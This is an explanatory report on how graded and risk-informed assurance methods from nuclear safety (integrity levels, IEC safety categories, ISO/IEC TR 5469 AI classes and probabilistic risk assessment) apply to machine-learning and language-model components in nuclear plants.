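# Graded and Risk-Informed Assurance of AI Software in Safety-Critical Industry: The Case of Nuclear Power

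## Safety functions, assurance and AI in a nuclear plant

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Graded assurance means checking a component more rigorously when its failure could do more harm and, in many versions, when that failure is more likely. Nuclear power, aviation, railways and the chemical industry all grade their checking, partly because no company has enough engineers to examine every valve and line of code as rigorously as the most critical ones. Engineers call the practice risk-informed when they use estimates of accident likelihood and consequence in addition to engineering rules and safety margins.

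These methods were developed for pumps, relays and hand-written programs, whose intended behaviour someone had specified in advance. Most AI components get their behaviour from data instead. Nuclear power is a good test of whether the methods still work for AI, because its grading is strict and well documented and its plants have started to buy AI.

### One reactor and the people around it

In a nuclear power reactor, fission in the fuel heats water to produce steam, which drives a turbine. A control system keeps power, pressure and temperature near their set values by making continual small adjustments. A separate protection system may go years without acting. When a sensor reading passes a limit, it drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds (a "trip"), and starts emergency cooling if needed. Operators in the control room supervise both systems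 and follow written procedures when something goes wrong. Maintenance planners decide which pumps to strip down and when, and engineers write the calculations, procedures and modification papers that everyone else relies on.

The sensors, logic and displays that measure, control and protect the plant make up its control and instrumentation, or C&I (I&C in American usage). C&I supports the plant's safety functions, which are the things it must do to prevent or limit harm: control the chain reaction, carry heat away from the fuel and hold radioactive material in. The plant must keep removing heat even after the reactor trips correctly, because radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off 6 or 7 per cent of full power in the first moments after shutdown. That is about 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and it takes hours to fall below 1 per cent. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in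 2011 tripped as designed when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted because the tsunami disabled their cooling.

When a control function fails, pressure or power drifts and somebody notices, but the failure of a protective function usually goes unnoticed. In its 2022 safety and security glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts equipment as failed as soon as it cannot function, whether or not it is needed at that moment, and warns that a failure in a backup may stay hidden until a test or a real emergency. Engineers therefore rate a protective function by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when it is needed.

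### Faults that arrive and faults that were always there

Hardware mostly fails at random, as parts wear, corrode or crack. Suppose a relay in one protection channel sticks about once in fifty years, and technicians test it once a year. A stuck relay goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the channel has failed at any given moment is roughly 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. If the plant needs a trip once a year, a pfd of 0.01 means one missed trip a century, which is far too many.

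The usual solution is redundancy, which means installing more equipment than the job strictly needs. If either of two channels can trip the reactor, the chance that both have failed is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Plants often install four channels and require two of them to signal before the reactor trips, so one faulty sensor can neither block a trip nor cause an unnecessary one.

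That multiplication holds only if the channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause. The IAEA's examples include a design deficiency, a maintenance error and a natural event. Suppose one in twenty of the relay failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a technician setting both relays wrongly. Shared causes then disable both channels with a probability of 0.01 × 0.05, or five in ten thousand, which is five times the probability from independent failures. Adding a third and fourth relay of the same make would hardly help.

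Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, meaning that a design or specification fault causes them and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. A program that gives a wrong answer for some combination of inputs would have given the same answer on the day of delivery, and will keep giving it until somebody changes the code. Copying the program into a second channel also copies the fault. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical guidance units. Both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other after a velocity-related figure grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The same code had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced so large a number.

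Engineers can still assign software a probability of failure on demand (pfd) by treating the plant's demands as random draws and estimating how often one will trigger a fault, but a believable number is hard to get. The IAEA notes that engineers usually quantify the reliability of hardware but judge that of software qualitatively, because there is no generally recognised way to measure it. Much of the difficulty with AI comes from this lack of a recognised measure, which was a problem before AI was used in plants.

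Designers guard against shared faults through diversity, which means using two or more independent ways of doing the same job that differ in some important respect, such as working principle, manufacturer or design team. A reactor might trip on high pressure and also on high temperature, so that a mistake about one limit does not defeat both trips. However, diversity protects only against faults that arise from the respects in which the two differ. If both trips run on the same make of computer, a fault in that make can still disable both.

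The same thinking applied to the whole plant is defence in depth. The IAEA describes five successive levels:

1. prevent departures from normal operation;
2. detect and correct the departures that happen anyway;
3. protect the core when correction fails;
4. limit a severe accident;
5. reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material.

In the running example, the control system works mostly at the first two levels and the protection system at the third, while operators have duties at nearly every level. The IAEA treats the independence of the levels as a necessary element of defence in depth, for the same arithmetical reason as with two relays.

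### How much checking is enough

A plant's owner and its regulator cannot analyse, test and review every item as thoroughly as the protection system, so under the graded approach they match their effort to each item's safety significance. In the IAEA's definition, the strictness of the controls should be proportionate, as far as practicable, to the likelihood and possible consequences of a loss of control.

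In principle, grading reduces the effort spent on a minor item but never the requirement it must meet. Immonen (2023), in *Graded approach to nuclear safety*, compared the definitions used by the IAEA, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the Canadian nuclear regulator, and found that under all of them grading must not compromise safety. The Canadian regulator is the most explicit, describing grading as applying requirements in proportion to risk rather than relaxing them. Yet it also lets an applicant argue that a detailed requirement need not apply where the design already meets the broader one behind it. To an outsider this looks much like relaxation, and whether it is depends on the quality of the applicant's evidence.

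There is also no formula for the grade. In the IAEA's method for regulators, staff identify the decision they face, rank the factors that bear on it (reactor power, how proven the technology is, the operator's record) and combine them, usually by expert judgement. Immonen concluded that the graded approach was "so far still a concept", with no single framework to suit most users. Canada's regulator counts novelty and lack of knowledge among its factors, which should lead to closer scrutiny of most AI components than their function alone would suggest.

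Regulators can grade by consequence alone or by risk, which is consequence combined with likelihood. One of the IAEA's definitions of risk is the sum, over all accident scenarios, of the probability of each scenario times a measure of its harm:

R = Σ pᵢ Cᵢ

(The agency adds that summing scenarios of very different severity is controversial, since a single average hides the rare catastrophe.)

Grading by consequence and grading by risk can give the same component different grades. Suppose a component's failure could lead to core damage, but only if an independent backup also fails. The plant calls on the component once a year, and it and its backup are each estimated to fail on one demand in a thousand, so the estimated frequency of core damage by this route is one in a million per year. Someone grading by consequence alone puts the component in the top grade whatever these figures are, because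 core damage is the worst outcome it can contribute to. Someone grading by risk may put it lower and use the saved effort elsewhere. If the component actually fails on one demand in ten, the frequency is a hundred times higher, at one in ten thousand per year. The risk grade would then be wrong, but the consequence grade would still hold because it did not depend on the estimate. Grading by consequence can waste effort, but it does not require a failure probability, which may be impossible to estimate.

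The IAEA's glossary offers a precedent for grading by consequence alone when likelihood is hard to quantify. For safety, the agency grades by both likelihood and consequence. For security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, it grades only by consequence. The glossary notes that likelihoods in security are very unlikely to be quantifiable, because they depend on human decisions and not on random processes. Software faults present a similar difficulty because no wear-out statistics describe them. *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, an IAEA requirements document, similarly ties the effort of assessment to "the possible radiation risks, and their uncertainties". That wording implies that not knowing how often a component fails is a reason to do more work on it.

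Safety classes and integrity levels set the measures required for building and checking a function according to its importance, and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents would occur.

### Components that learn from data

A machine-learning component is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. To build one that gives early warning of bearing failures in a plant's pumps, developers collect thousands of vibration recordings and label each by whether the bearing failed soon afterwards. A training program feeds a recording into the formula, compares the output with the label, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this many times. Developers then test the result on recordings kept out of training. If it does well, they have a useful detector, but no one has written a rule for what a failing bearing sounds like, and an assessor who opens the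 file finds only numbers. Other kinds of training use unlabelled data, or reward the program for reaching a goal. The consultancy Adelard, which studied the subject for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), stresses in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) that the training data should represent the job the component will do. A detector trained on one make of pump, for example, may be useless on another.

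If the developers freeze the network's weights before delivery, the assessor can at least test the same network that will run in the plant. A fixed network run the same way gives the same output for the same input, which is close to what the IAEA calls deterministic behaviour. Its mistakes are therefore systematic, like those of ordinary software. If it misinterprets a vibration pattern once, every copy will misinterpret that pattern every time.

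A network that keeps learning in service can adapt to slow changes, such as the ageing of a pump, but it will no longer be the same component that was tested. Adelard argues that assessors would have to show that every possible change in such a system's behaviour is safe. It considers this infeasible in most cases and mostly confines its analysis to fixed systems, as it did in its earlier study, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021). Operators can instead retrain the network offline on new data, but each version then has to be assessed as a new component.

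A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually has fixed numbers too, but it is harder to assess than the bearing detector. It accepts any text and can produce any text, so nobody can list all the inputs or the correct outputs. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the plant uses the model over a network, the supplier may replace it with a newer one, and earlier test results would then apply to a model the plant no longer uses.

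### Where AI touches the plant

Grading depends most on what the AI's output acts on. The same network might sort old fault reports or determine when to trip the reactor, and the two jobs require very different evidence.

| What the AI touches | Example | How a mistake could reach the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Searching fault reports, drafting licensing papers | An engineer accepts a false statement and builds on it |
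| Maintenance and monitoring | Predicting pump failures, reading inspection images | A worn part stays in service |
| Operator advice | Suggesting the cause of an alarm | An operator takes a wrong step, or the right one too late |
| Control | Adjusting power or coolant flow | The plant drifts and the protection system has to act |
| Protection | Deciding when to trip | The reactor keeps running when it should stop |

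Further down the table, fewer people and systems can stop a mistake from affecting the fuel. But the order is only a rough guide to harm, because an incorrect figure in a safety calculation can put a wrong trip limit in all four protection channels, where it may remain for years.

US agencies have written "super intelligence (SI)" for AI since Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, explains in *Super Intelligence* (NRC, 2026) that both terms cover the same technologies. But some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

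Nuclear plants clearly use AI for document work. During 2026, vendors offered AI to nearly all of the US fleet of 94 reactors, and most accepted, according to an October IEEE Spectrum article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). "Accepted" may mean anything from a trial to daily use, and some of the figures come from the vendors. The two products in the article, from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon, are language models that help staff with records and paperwork. Their output goes to humans, and they are not used in plant operations.

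That separation is not clear-cut. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon's assistant, NIVA, draws on operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. In August, World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reported that the firm planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of the year. A technician who asks such a tool why a valve keeps sticking, and then acts on the answer, is using it for maintenance rather than just to consult documents, even though nobody has installed anything new.

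There is less evidence about maintenance itself. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes AI helping a team review component inspection data during an outage, when each hour of delay keeps the plant shut. This trade magazine illustration is good evidence that such tools exist, but weak evidence of how many plants rely on them. Operators are first getting AI in training. Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are building it into control-room simulators, according to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. A bad suggestion in a simulator cannot disturb a reactor, but it could teach an operator the wrong habit.

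AI control of reactors is still being researched. In September, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported that Purdue University engineers had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. Automatic control does not require machine learning, so the test does not by itself show AI controlling a reactor. Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the US Department of Energy addresses AI control more directly. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes work at the national laboratories on using AI to automate reactor control and cut licensing paperwork.

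None of these accounts describes a learned component inside a protection system, but AI may get close to one through purchased products. Plants buy off-the-shelf industrial products for their C&I, and Adelard expects such products to increasingly contain code written by language models. This code could be checked like any other software, but the buyer might not know that a model had written it. Buying from two suppliers would also provide less diversity if both had used the same model.

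## Grading by consequence: safety classes and integrity levels

Much of industry's established method for grading conventional software comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic safety systems of every kind. The standard, which individual industries adapt, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a band of required reliability, and SIL 4 is the strictest.

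A function that acts at most about once a year, such as an emergency trip, has a limit on its probability of failure on demand (pfd). One that acts more often, or continuously, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. In the table below, the figures per demand follow Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The hourly figures for SIL 1 to SIL 3 match those in Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a supplier's guide to the machinery standard. The last column converts the hourly figures into years of continuous running.

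| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

### From a hazard to a list of measures

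In a chemical works, for example, a control system might adjust the feed valve of a pressurised vessel. Analysts examine the design using guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", which are in the list that the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives its customers. Applying "more" to pressure leads them to the case where the feed valve sticks open and the vessel bursts, killing someone nearby.

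Suppose the valve sticks open once in five years, and a mechanical relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. The vessel would then burst 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times per year, or once in 500 years. If the company tolerates such an accident no more than once in 100,000 years, it must reduce the frequency by a further factor of 200. An electronic trip that shuts a second feed valve must therefore have a pfd of 0.005 or less, which puts it in SIL 2.

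Besides consequences, this calculation uses only the likelihoods of other equipment failing. It sets the trip's pfd as a requirement, so the analysts don't have to estimate how often its software fails. Where the likelihoods for the other equipment are also uncertain, the process-industry standard from IEC (2016) offers a chart called a risk graph. A team picks broad categories for the severity of the harm, how often people are present and their chance of escape, then reads the SIL off the chart.

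The SIL determines how engineers build the trip. They calculate the hardware's pfd from failure rates and test intervals, as with the relays in the previous section, and choose software techniques from tables in Part 3 of the standard. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a draft of the next edition, describes these techniques as graded against the required "systematic capability", a rating of how well an item's development guards against design faults.

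Structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have run, shows how the grading works. At SIL 2, the 2010 edition gives its strongest recommendation to tests that run every statement at least once. At SIL 3, this recommendation extends to every branch, so testers try each "if" both ways. At SIL 4, it also extends to showing that each condition within a compound decision can change the outcome by itself. Adler and Klaes (2022) note in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that developers can meet the same SIL with different combinations of measures.

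### The nuclear version and its neighbours

Nuclear power has its own adaptation of IEC 61508, headed by IEC 61513. It has no numbered reliability bands. Instead, IEC 61226, whose current edition dates from 2020, sorts functions into three categories by the part they play in safety:

- Category A functions play the main part in preventing or limiting an accident. Tripping the reactor and starting emergency cooling are examples.
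- Category B functions support those in category A or make it less likely that the plant will need them. An example is a control function that keeps pressure within the range that the safety analysis assumes.
- Category C functions contribute indirectly, as fire detection does.

Software for category A must meet IEC 60880, which requires people independent of the designers to verify each stage and calls for defences against common-cause failure. Software for categories B and C follows IEC 62138, which is less strict and makes it easier to use existing products.

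Suppliers of protection systems usually sell a platform, which is a family of processors, input cards, system software and engineering tools that each plant configures for itself. IEC 63413, published in March 2026 as *Nuclear power plants*, splits approval of these platforms into two steps. The supplier first qualifies the platform against the requirements it expects plants to have. Each plant then shows that the platform meets its own needs and qualifies the functions it has built on the platform. According to IEC, it had been unclear how to apply the nuclear standards consistently to a product not designed for a particular plant. The new standard builds on the 2006 edition of IEC 60880 and the 2018 edition of IEC 62138, so its software rules predate most industrial use of machine learning.

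Process plants use SILs directly, through IEC 61511. The set that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 main part with its 2017 amendment. Railways also use four SILs, and in Europe EN 50716 replaced the software standard EN 50128 in 2023. Aviation grades more purely by consequence. Its software standard, DO-178C, has levels A to E, which depend on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, from catastrophic to none. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none.

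### Whether the process delivers the reliability

All these schemes rely on some version of the same argument:

1. The consequences of a failure determine how reliable the function must be.
2. The required reliability, expressed as a level, determines the development process.
3. Software developed by that process is as reliable as the level requires.

Policy and arithmetic determine how reliable a system must be given the consequences of its failure, as with the vessel. Analysts can get this step wrong by overlooking a hazard, but others can check their reasoning on paper. Committees wrote the tables that assign a process to each level, and the evidence that these processes deliver the required reliability is weak.

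Adler and Klaes, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, point out that the standards contain no metric for how well a software measure works. The numerical target for each SIL applies only to random hardware faults, and the standards class every software fault as systematic. The engineers who build the vessel's trip therefore show by calculation that its sensors and valves meet the 0.005 target. For the program, they show only that they applied the SIL 2 measures, which no calculation connects to that target.

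Such a calculation would be hard to construct. A good process reduces the number of faults left in the software, but the pfd depends on how often real demands trigger those faults. Two teams could follow the same process, produce equally good development records and leave one fault each. One program might still fail on one demand in twenty, which reaches only SIL 1, while the other fails on one in a million, which is better than SIL 4 requires.

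Few studies have examined finished software. Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported in 2003 on analyses of military aircraft code, some of it written to aviation's level A and some to level B. The analysts found no clear difference between the two levels in the faults that remained. They found far fewer faults in code written in SPARK, a restricted language designed for mathematical proof, so the choice of method can matter a good deal. Fault counts, however, are only indirect evidence about failures in service.

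Earlier editions of the nuclear standard IEC 61226 suggested that the reliability claimed for a single software-based system should be no better than one failure in ten thousand demands, even if the system was built to the highest standard. British nuclear regulators look for evidence of a good process, which they call production excellence, and also want independent checks of the finished product.

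Defenders of integrity levels can argue that the levels are useful even if they don't establish a failure rate. More review and testing find more faults, so SIL 3 software should on average be better than SIL 1 software from the same company. The levels also direct scarce reviewers to the software whose failure would do the most harm. This is the explicit position in aviation, where a software level under DO-178C does not imply a failure rate.

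This is a good defence of using the levels to allocate effort, but it does not justify entering a pfd of 0.001 in a plant model just because a supplier followed the measures for SIL 3. The next edition of IEC 61508 should make that mistake less likely, since IEC (2026) lists among its changes a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its software has achieved. The defence also depends on the extra measures being able to find the kinds of fault the technology tends to have, which engineers can usually assume for ordinary programs.

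### What the measures show about a trained network

In the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO and IEC went through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row to see which measures suit AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report distinguishes the parts of an AI system that are the same in every application, such as mathematical libraries, from those specific to one use, chiefly the trained model. The usual measures work on the libraries, which are ordinary code, but many of these measures are not meaningful when applied to the model.

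Traceability means linking each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it. If a trip must act above a certain pressure, an assessor can follow that requirement to a few lines of code and then to a test. TR 5469 marks most of the traceability rows as applicable to AI. But it also explains that the choice of training data replaces the individual statements of a specification, which leaves no such statements to trace.

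The two positions are compatible if a trace may end at a set of data. The developers of the bearing detector in the previous section could link "detect failures in cold weather" to a set of winter recordings and a winter test, but not to any particular weights. They also could not assume that adding winter recordings would affect only cold-weather performance, because retraining can change how the network handles every other condition. In ordinary safety software, engineers try to keep the defences against different hazards from interfering with one another, so that they can check each separately.

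Code review also reveals less about a trained model than about an ordinary program. Reviewers of an ordinary program look for errors such as a wrong comparison or a missing case, and coding standards forbid constructions that often lead to mistakes, such as unstructured jumps. TR 5469 rates these coding rules "very difficult" to apply to trained models. The detector could contain no forbidden constructions and still be useless. A reviewer can check that its code multiplies and adds correctly, but cannot tell from a weight of 0.37 whether it will recognise a cracked bearing.

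Structural coverage loses the most value when applied to neural networks. A simple network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a test with a single vibration recording can achieve 100 per cent statement coverage. Coverage is useful for ordinary software because the structure of the code partly follows the structure of the problem. If a program has a separate branch for a failed sensor, developers must test what happens when a sensor fails to meet the coverage target. TR 5469 notes that most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence, so many existing test techniques become inefficient or do not work at all.

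Lines of code are a poor measure of a neural network's size, so the report suggests setting complexity limits by the number of nodes, connections or layers instead. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI system but hardly for the whole. Other established measures also work well for AI, including black-box and stress testing, fault trees, version control and repeat testing after changes. These examine what the system does or how its owners manage it, so they don't require an understanding of its internal logic.

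A supplier could therefore apply every SIL 3 measure to the software that runs a neural network and find out almost nothing about the behaviour the network has learned. The argument that higher levels at least mean better software also fails for such a component, unless someone provides measures that find faults in learned behaviour.

### Extending the standards to machine learning

In 2022, in work from the German project ExamAI, Adler and Klaes argued against one possible remedy, which is to write new tables of measures for machine learning and select from them by SIL. They reasoned that the new measures should be as effective at each SIL as the old ones, but that nobody has stated how effective the old ones are. They also doubted that AI could meet the SIL failure limits. SIL 4 allows at most one failure in ten thousand demands, while they put the error rate of typical classifiers at between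 one in ten and one in a thousand.

That comparison is rough, because a SIL figure measures failures of a whole function per demand, whereas an error rate covers single classifications. A camera system that misses a person in one frame may detect them in the next, unless the same clothing or lighting causes the same error every time. Adler and Klaes also judge the network against a number that, by their own account, the standards do not apply to software. Their first objection is stronger, because better models would not remove it. They proposed that developers write an assurance case (called a safety case when it concerns safety), which argues from evidence that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient.

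TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, January 2024) takes a different approach. It keeps the SILs, since a function needs the same reliability whether a relay or a neural network performs it, and adds a classification for the AI. This classification starts with a usage level, which depends on what the AI does. The plant examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a nuclear plant |
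|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system and can make automatic decisions | A network that trips the reactor |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses faults in the trip channels |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety system whose resulting function can decide automatically | A language model that writes trip logic |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety system, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
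| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller whose errors cause extra trips |
| D | Is separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | A records search on an isolated network |

The classification also has three technology classes, which depend on how well assessors can examine the AI. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but developers can identify additional methods that give the required properties. In Class III, no adequate set of methods is known, and the report gives no way to assure such AI at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts are enough for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

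The committee's examples suggest how much depends on Class II. Two of them, both at level A1, are a car's camera system and a warehouse robot that makes a protective stop when a neural network detects from camera images that something is too close. The committee puts the car's network in Class II because it can name methods for achieving each property it wants. For specifying the training data, it lists methods such as manual curation and active learning, in which developers use the model to help choose which examples to label. Naming a method does not establish how well it works, and the committee concedes that effectiveness varies with the application. A Class II developer thus gets a list of measures, much as a SIL 2 developer does. Neither list has been proved to deliver the intended reliability, and there is far less experience to support the Class II list.

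Designers can also avoid the problem by changing the usage level. If a conventional trip takes over the safety function, the AI moves from A1 to C. Assessors can then concentrate on the trip and on whether the AI's mistakes would trigger it too often.

TR 5469 offers information and examples but contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. It was a single working draft in May 2024 and has since become three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, according to DIN's German project notice, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 gives guidance, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes. Part 3 gives examples and was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Carmakers already have a specification for AI in safety-related vehicle systems, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) published in December 2024.

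The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to completion. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition remains in force. It mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use from SIL 2 upwards. Under the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the new Part 1 alone would cover Class I software, and Part 1 together with TS 22440 would cover Class II. For Class III, engineers could assign a SIL only to the hardware. If that wording survives and TS 22440 is late, the main standard will refer developers of Class II systems to requirements that have not yet been published.

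These changes will not automatically apply to nuclear plants, because the plants follow IEC 61513 and its companion standards. IEC 63413 does allow assessors to adapt its principles to judge new design techniques. Its two steps would suit part of an AI product. The processor and mathematical libraries are ordinary hardware and code, so a supplier could qualify them once for many plants. The trained network would be harder to qualify in advance, because its behaviour depends on how closely the training data match each plant's pumps, sensors and operating history.

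## Grading by risk: probabilistic analysis in reactor licensing

A safety integrity level specifies how reliable a function must be. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts instead start with how often they expect each component to fail and calculate how often the plant would have an accident. The NRC uses the results to decide which plant changes to approve and which equipment to check most closely. Analysts can include an AI component in the model like any other part, provided that somebody can supply its probability of failure.

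### From lost feedwater to core damage

In the commonest type of reactor, feedwater pumps supply the steam generators that carry heat away from the core. Suppose a plant loses this supply once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The reactor trips, but decay heat continues, so an emergency feedwater system has to start. If that fails, the plant has a backup cooling system with its own sensors and controls, which fails once in a thousand demands. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

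An event tree follows the accident forward from this initiating event. It branches at each safety system into success and failure, and analysts multiply the probabilities along each path.

| Emergency feedwater | Backup cooling | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core safe | About 0.05 |
| Fails (0.0016) | Works | Core safe | About 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fails (0.0016) | Fails (0.001) | Core damage | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

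The figure of 0.0016 comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to the component failures that could cause it. This emergency system has one start signal and two pumps, either of which can do the job. It therefore fails if any one of these things happens:

- the start signal fails (0.001);
- both pumps fail independently (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001);
- one shared cause disables both pumps (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005).

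Analysts call each of these a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that defeats the system only if all of them occur. Adding the three probabilities slightly overstates the total, but the error is negligible at these values. The start signal contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year, so making that signal more reliable would help more than adding a third pump.

A full PRA repeats this exercise for pipe breaks, losses of grid power, fires, floods, earthquakes and many other events. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency (CDF). In this example it is 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 100,000 years of running one reactor. Analysts often extend the model to the large early release frequency (LERF), which counts accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away. American plants generally calculate both,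 according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026.

According to the same document, PRA finds weaknesses that a conventional analysis can miss. Conventional, or deterministic, analysis assumes a fixed list of accidents and shows that the plant survives each one with a margin. It might not reveal that two systems described separately in the safety report depend on the same cooling fan. But a PRA contains only the failures its analysts thought of, and its numbers for the rarest events are partly judgement. The NRC therefore uses PRA to supplement the deterministic rules, and a plant with a low CDF must still meet them.

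### How much extra risk the NRC accepts

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives acceptance guidelines for the increase in risk when a plant's owner proposes a change to its licence. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998 and last revised it in January 2018.

| Increase in CDF per year | The NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change without requiring a figure for total CDF, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
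| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers the change if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider the change |

The corresponding limits for LERF are ten times lower. The guidelines are based on safety goals that the Commission adopted in 1986, under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer.

A small increase is only one of five conditions. The change must also comply with the regulations (or come with a request for an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and include monitoring afterwards to check that the equipment performs as assumed in the analysis. The guide does not treat its boundaries as sharp lines, because the uncertainty in a CDF is usually far larger than the difference between, say, 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

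### "Safety-related" and "safety-significant"

American regulations traditionally divide equipment into safety-related and non-safety-related. Equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it to keep the coolant in, shut the reactor down or limit any release of radioactive material in the accidents its designers had to assume. Such equipment must meet special requirements for quality assurance, testing and resistance to heat and radiation. This division grades equipment by function, much as IEC 61226 does, and does not account for how much each item contributes to the total risk.

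PRAs showed that the division was often a poor guide to risk. Some safety-related valves contribute next to nothing to CDF, while an ordinary pump outside the special requirements may be the last thing that can cool the core in a long blackout. In 2004 the NRC issued a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that keeps the old division and crosses it with a new one. It yields four risk-informed safety classes (RISC):

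| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: the special requirements continue to apply | RISC-3: the owner may replace many of them with ordinary industrial practice |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: the owner must make sure it performs as the PRA assumes | RISC-4: no special requirements |

Owners adopt the rule mainly for the savings on RISC-3 equipment. They must still have reasonable confidence that this equipment will work in an accident, but they can buy a valve, for example, without the full nuclear paperwork. In return, they take on extra duties for RISC-2 equipment.

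Many AI tools would belong in the bottom row. A network that helps operators diagnose an accident would probably not be safety-related, since the plant's formal analysis does not rely on it. It could still be safety-significant if operators come to depend on it, and RISC-2 is meant for such cases.

A panel of plant engineers, operators and risk specialists assigns the classes. It uses the PRA but also considers defence in depth and things the model leaves out. Immonen reports that the Finnish regulator's guide on management systems similarly requires plants to consider novelty and lack of experience as well as the PRA when judging safety significance. The American panel must also account for the possibility that the looser treatment makes equipment less reliable. Under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, analysts typically multiply the failure rates of all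 RISC-3 equipment simultaneously by a factor of three to five and check that CDF and LERF rise only a little.

A factor of five is a comfortable margin for valves and motors, because decades of records limit how wrong the estimate can be. A newly trained network has no such records, and its true failure probability could easily be twenty times the estimate.

### Ranking a component and accepting its risk

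To decide what is safety-significant, analysts use two importance measures. Both start from the fact that CDF depends on a component's failure probability, p, in a straight line:

CDF = A + B·p

A is the frequency of core damage that does not involve the component. B is what the frequency of core damage through the component would be if it never worked. In the feedwater example, B for the start signal is 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which is how often the plant loses feedwater and the backup also fails. With a total CDF of 10⁻⁵, A is 9.95 × 10⁻⁶.

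The Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of CDF that involves the component's failure:

FV = B·p / (A + B·p)

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which CDF would rise if the component were certain to fail:

RAW = (A + B) / (A + B·p)

Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, which the NRC endorsed in 2006, a component is a candidate for the safety-significant classes if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its RAW exceeds 2. For an event in which several components fail together from a shared cause, the RAW threshold is 20.

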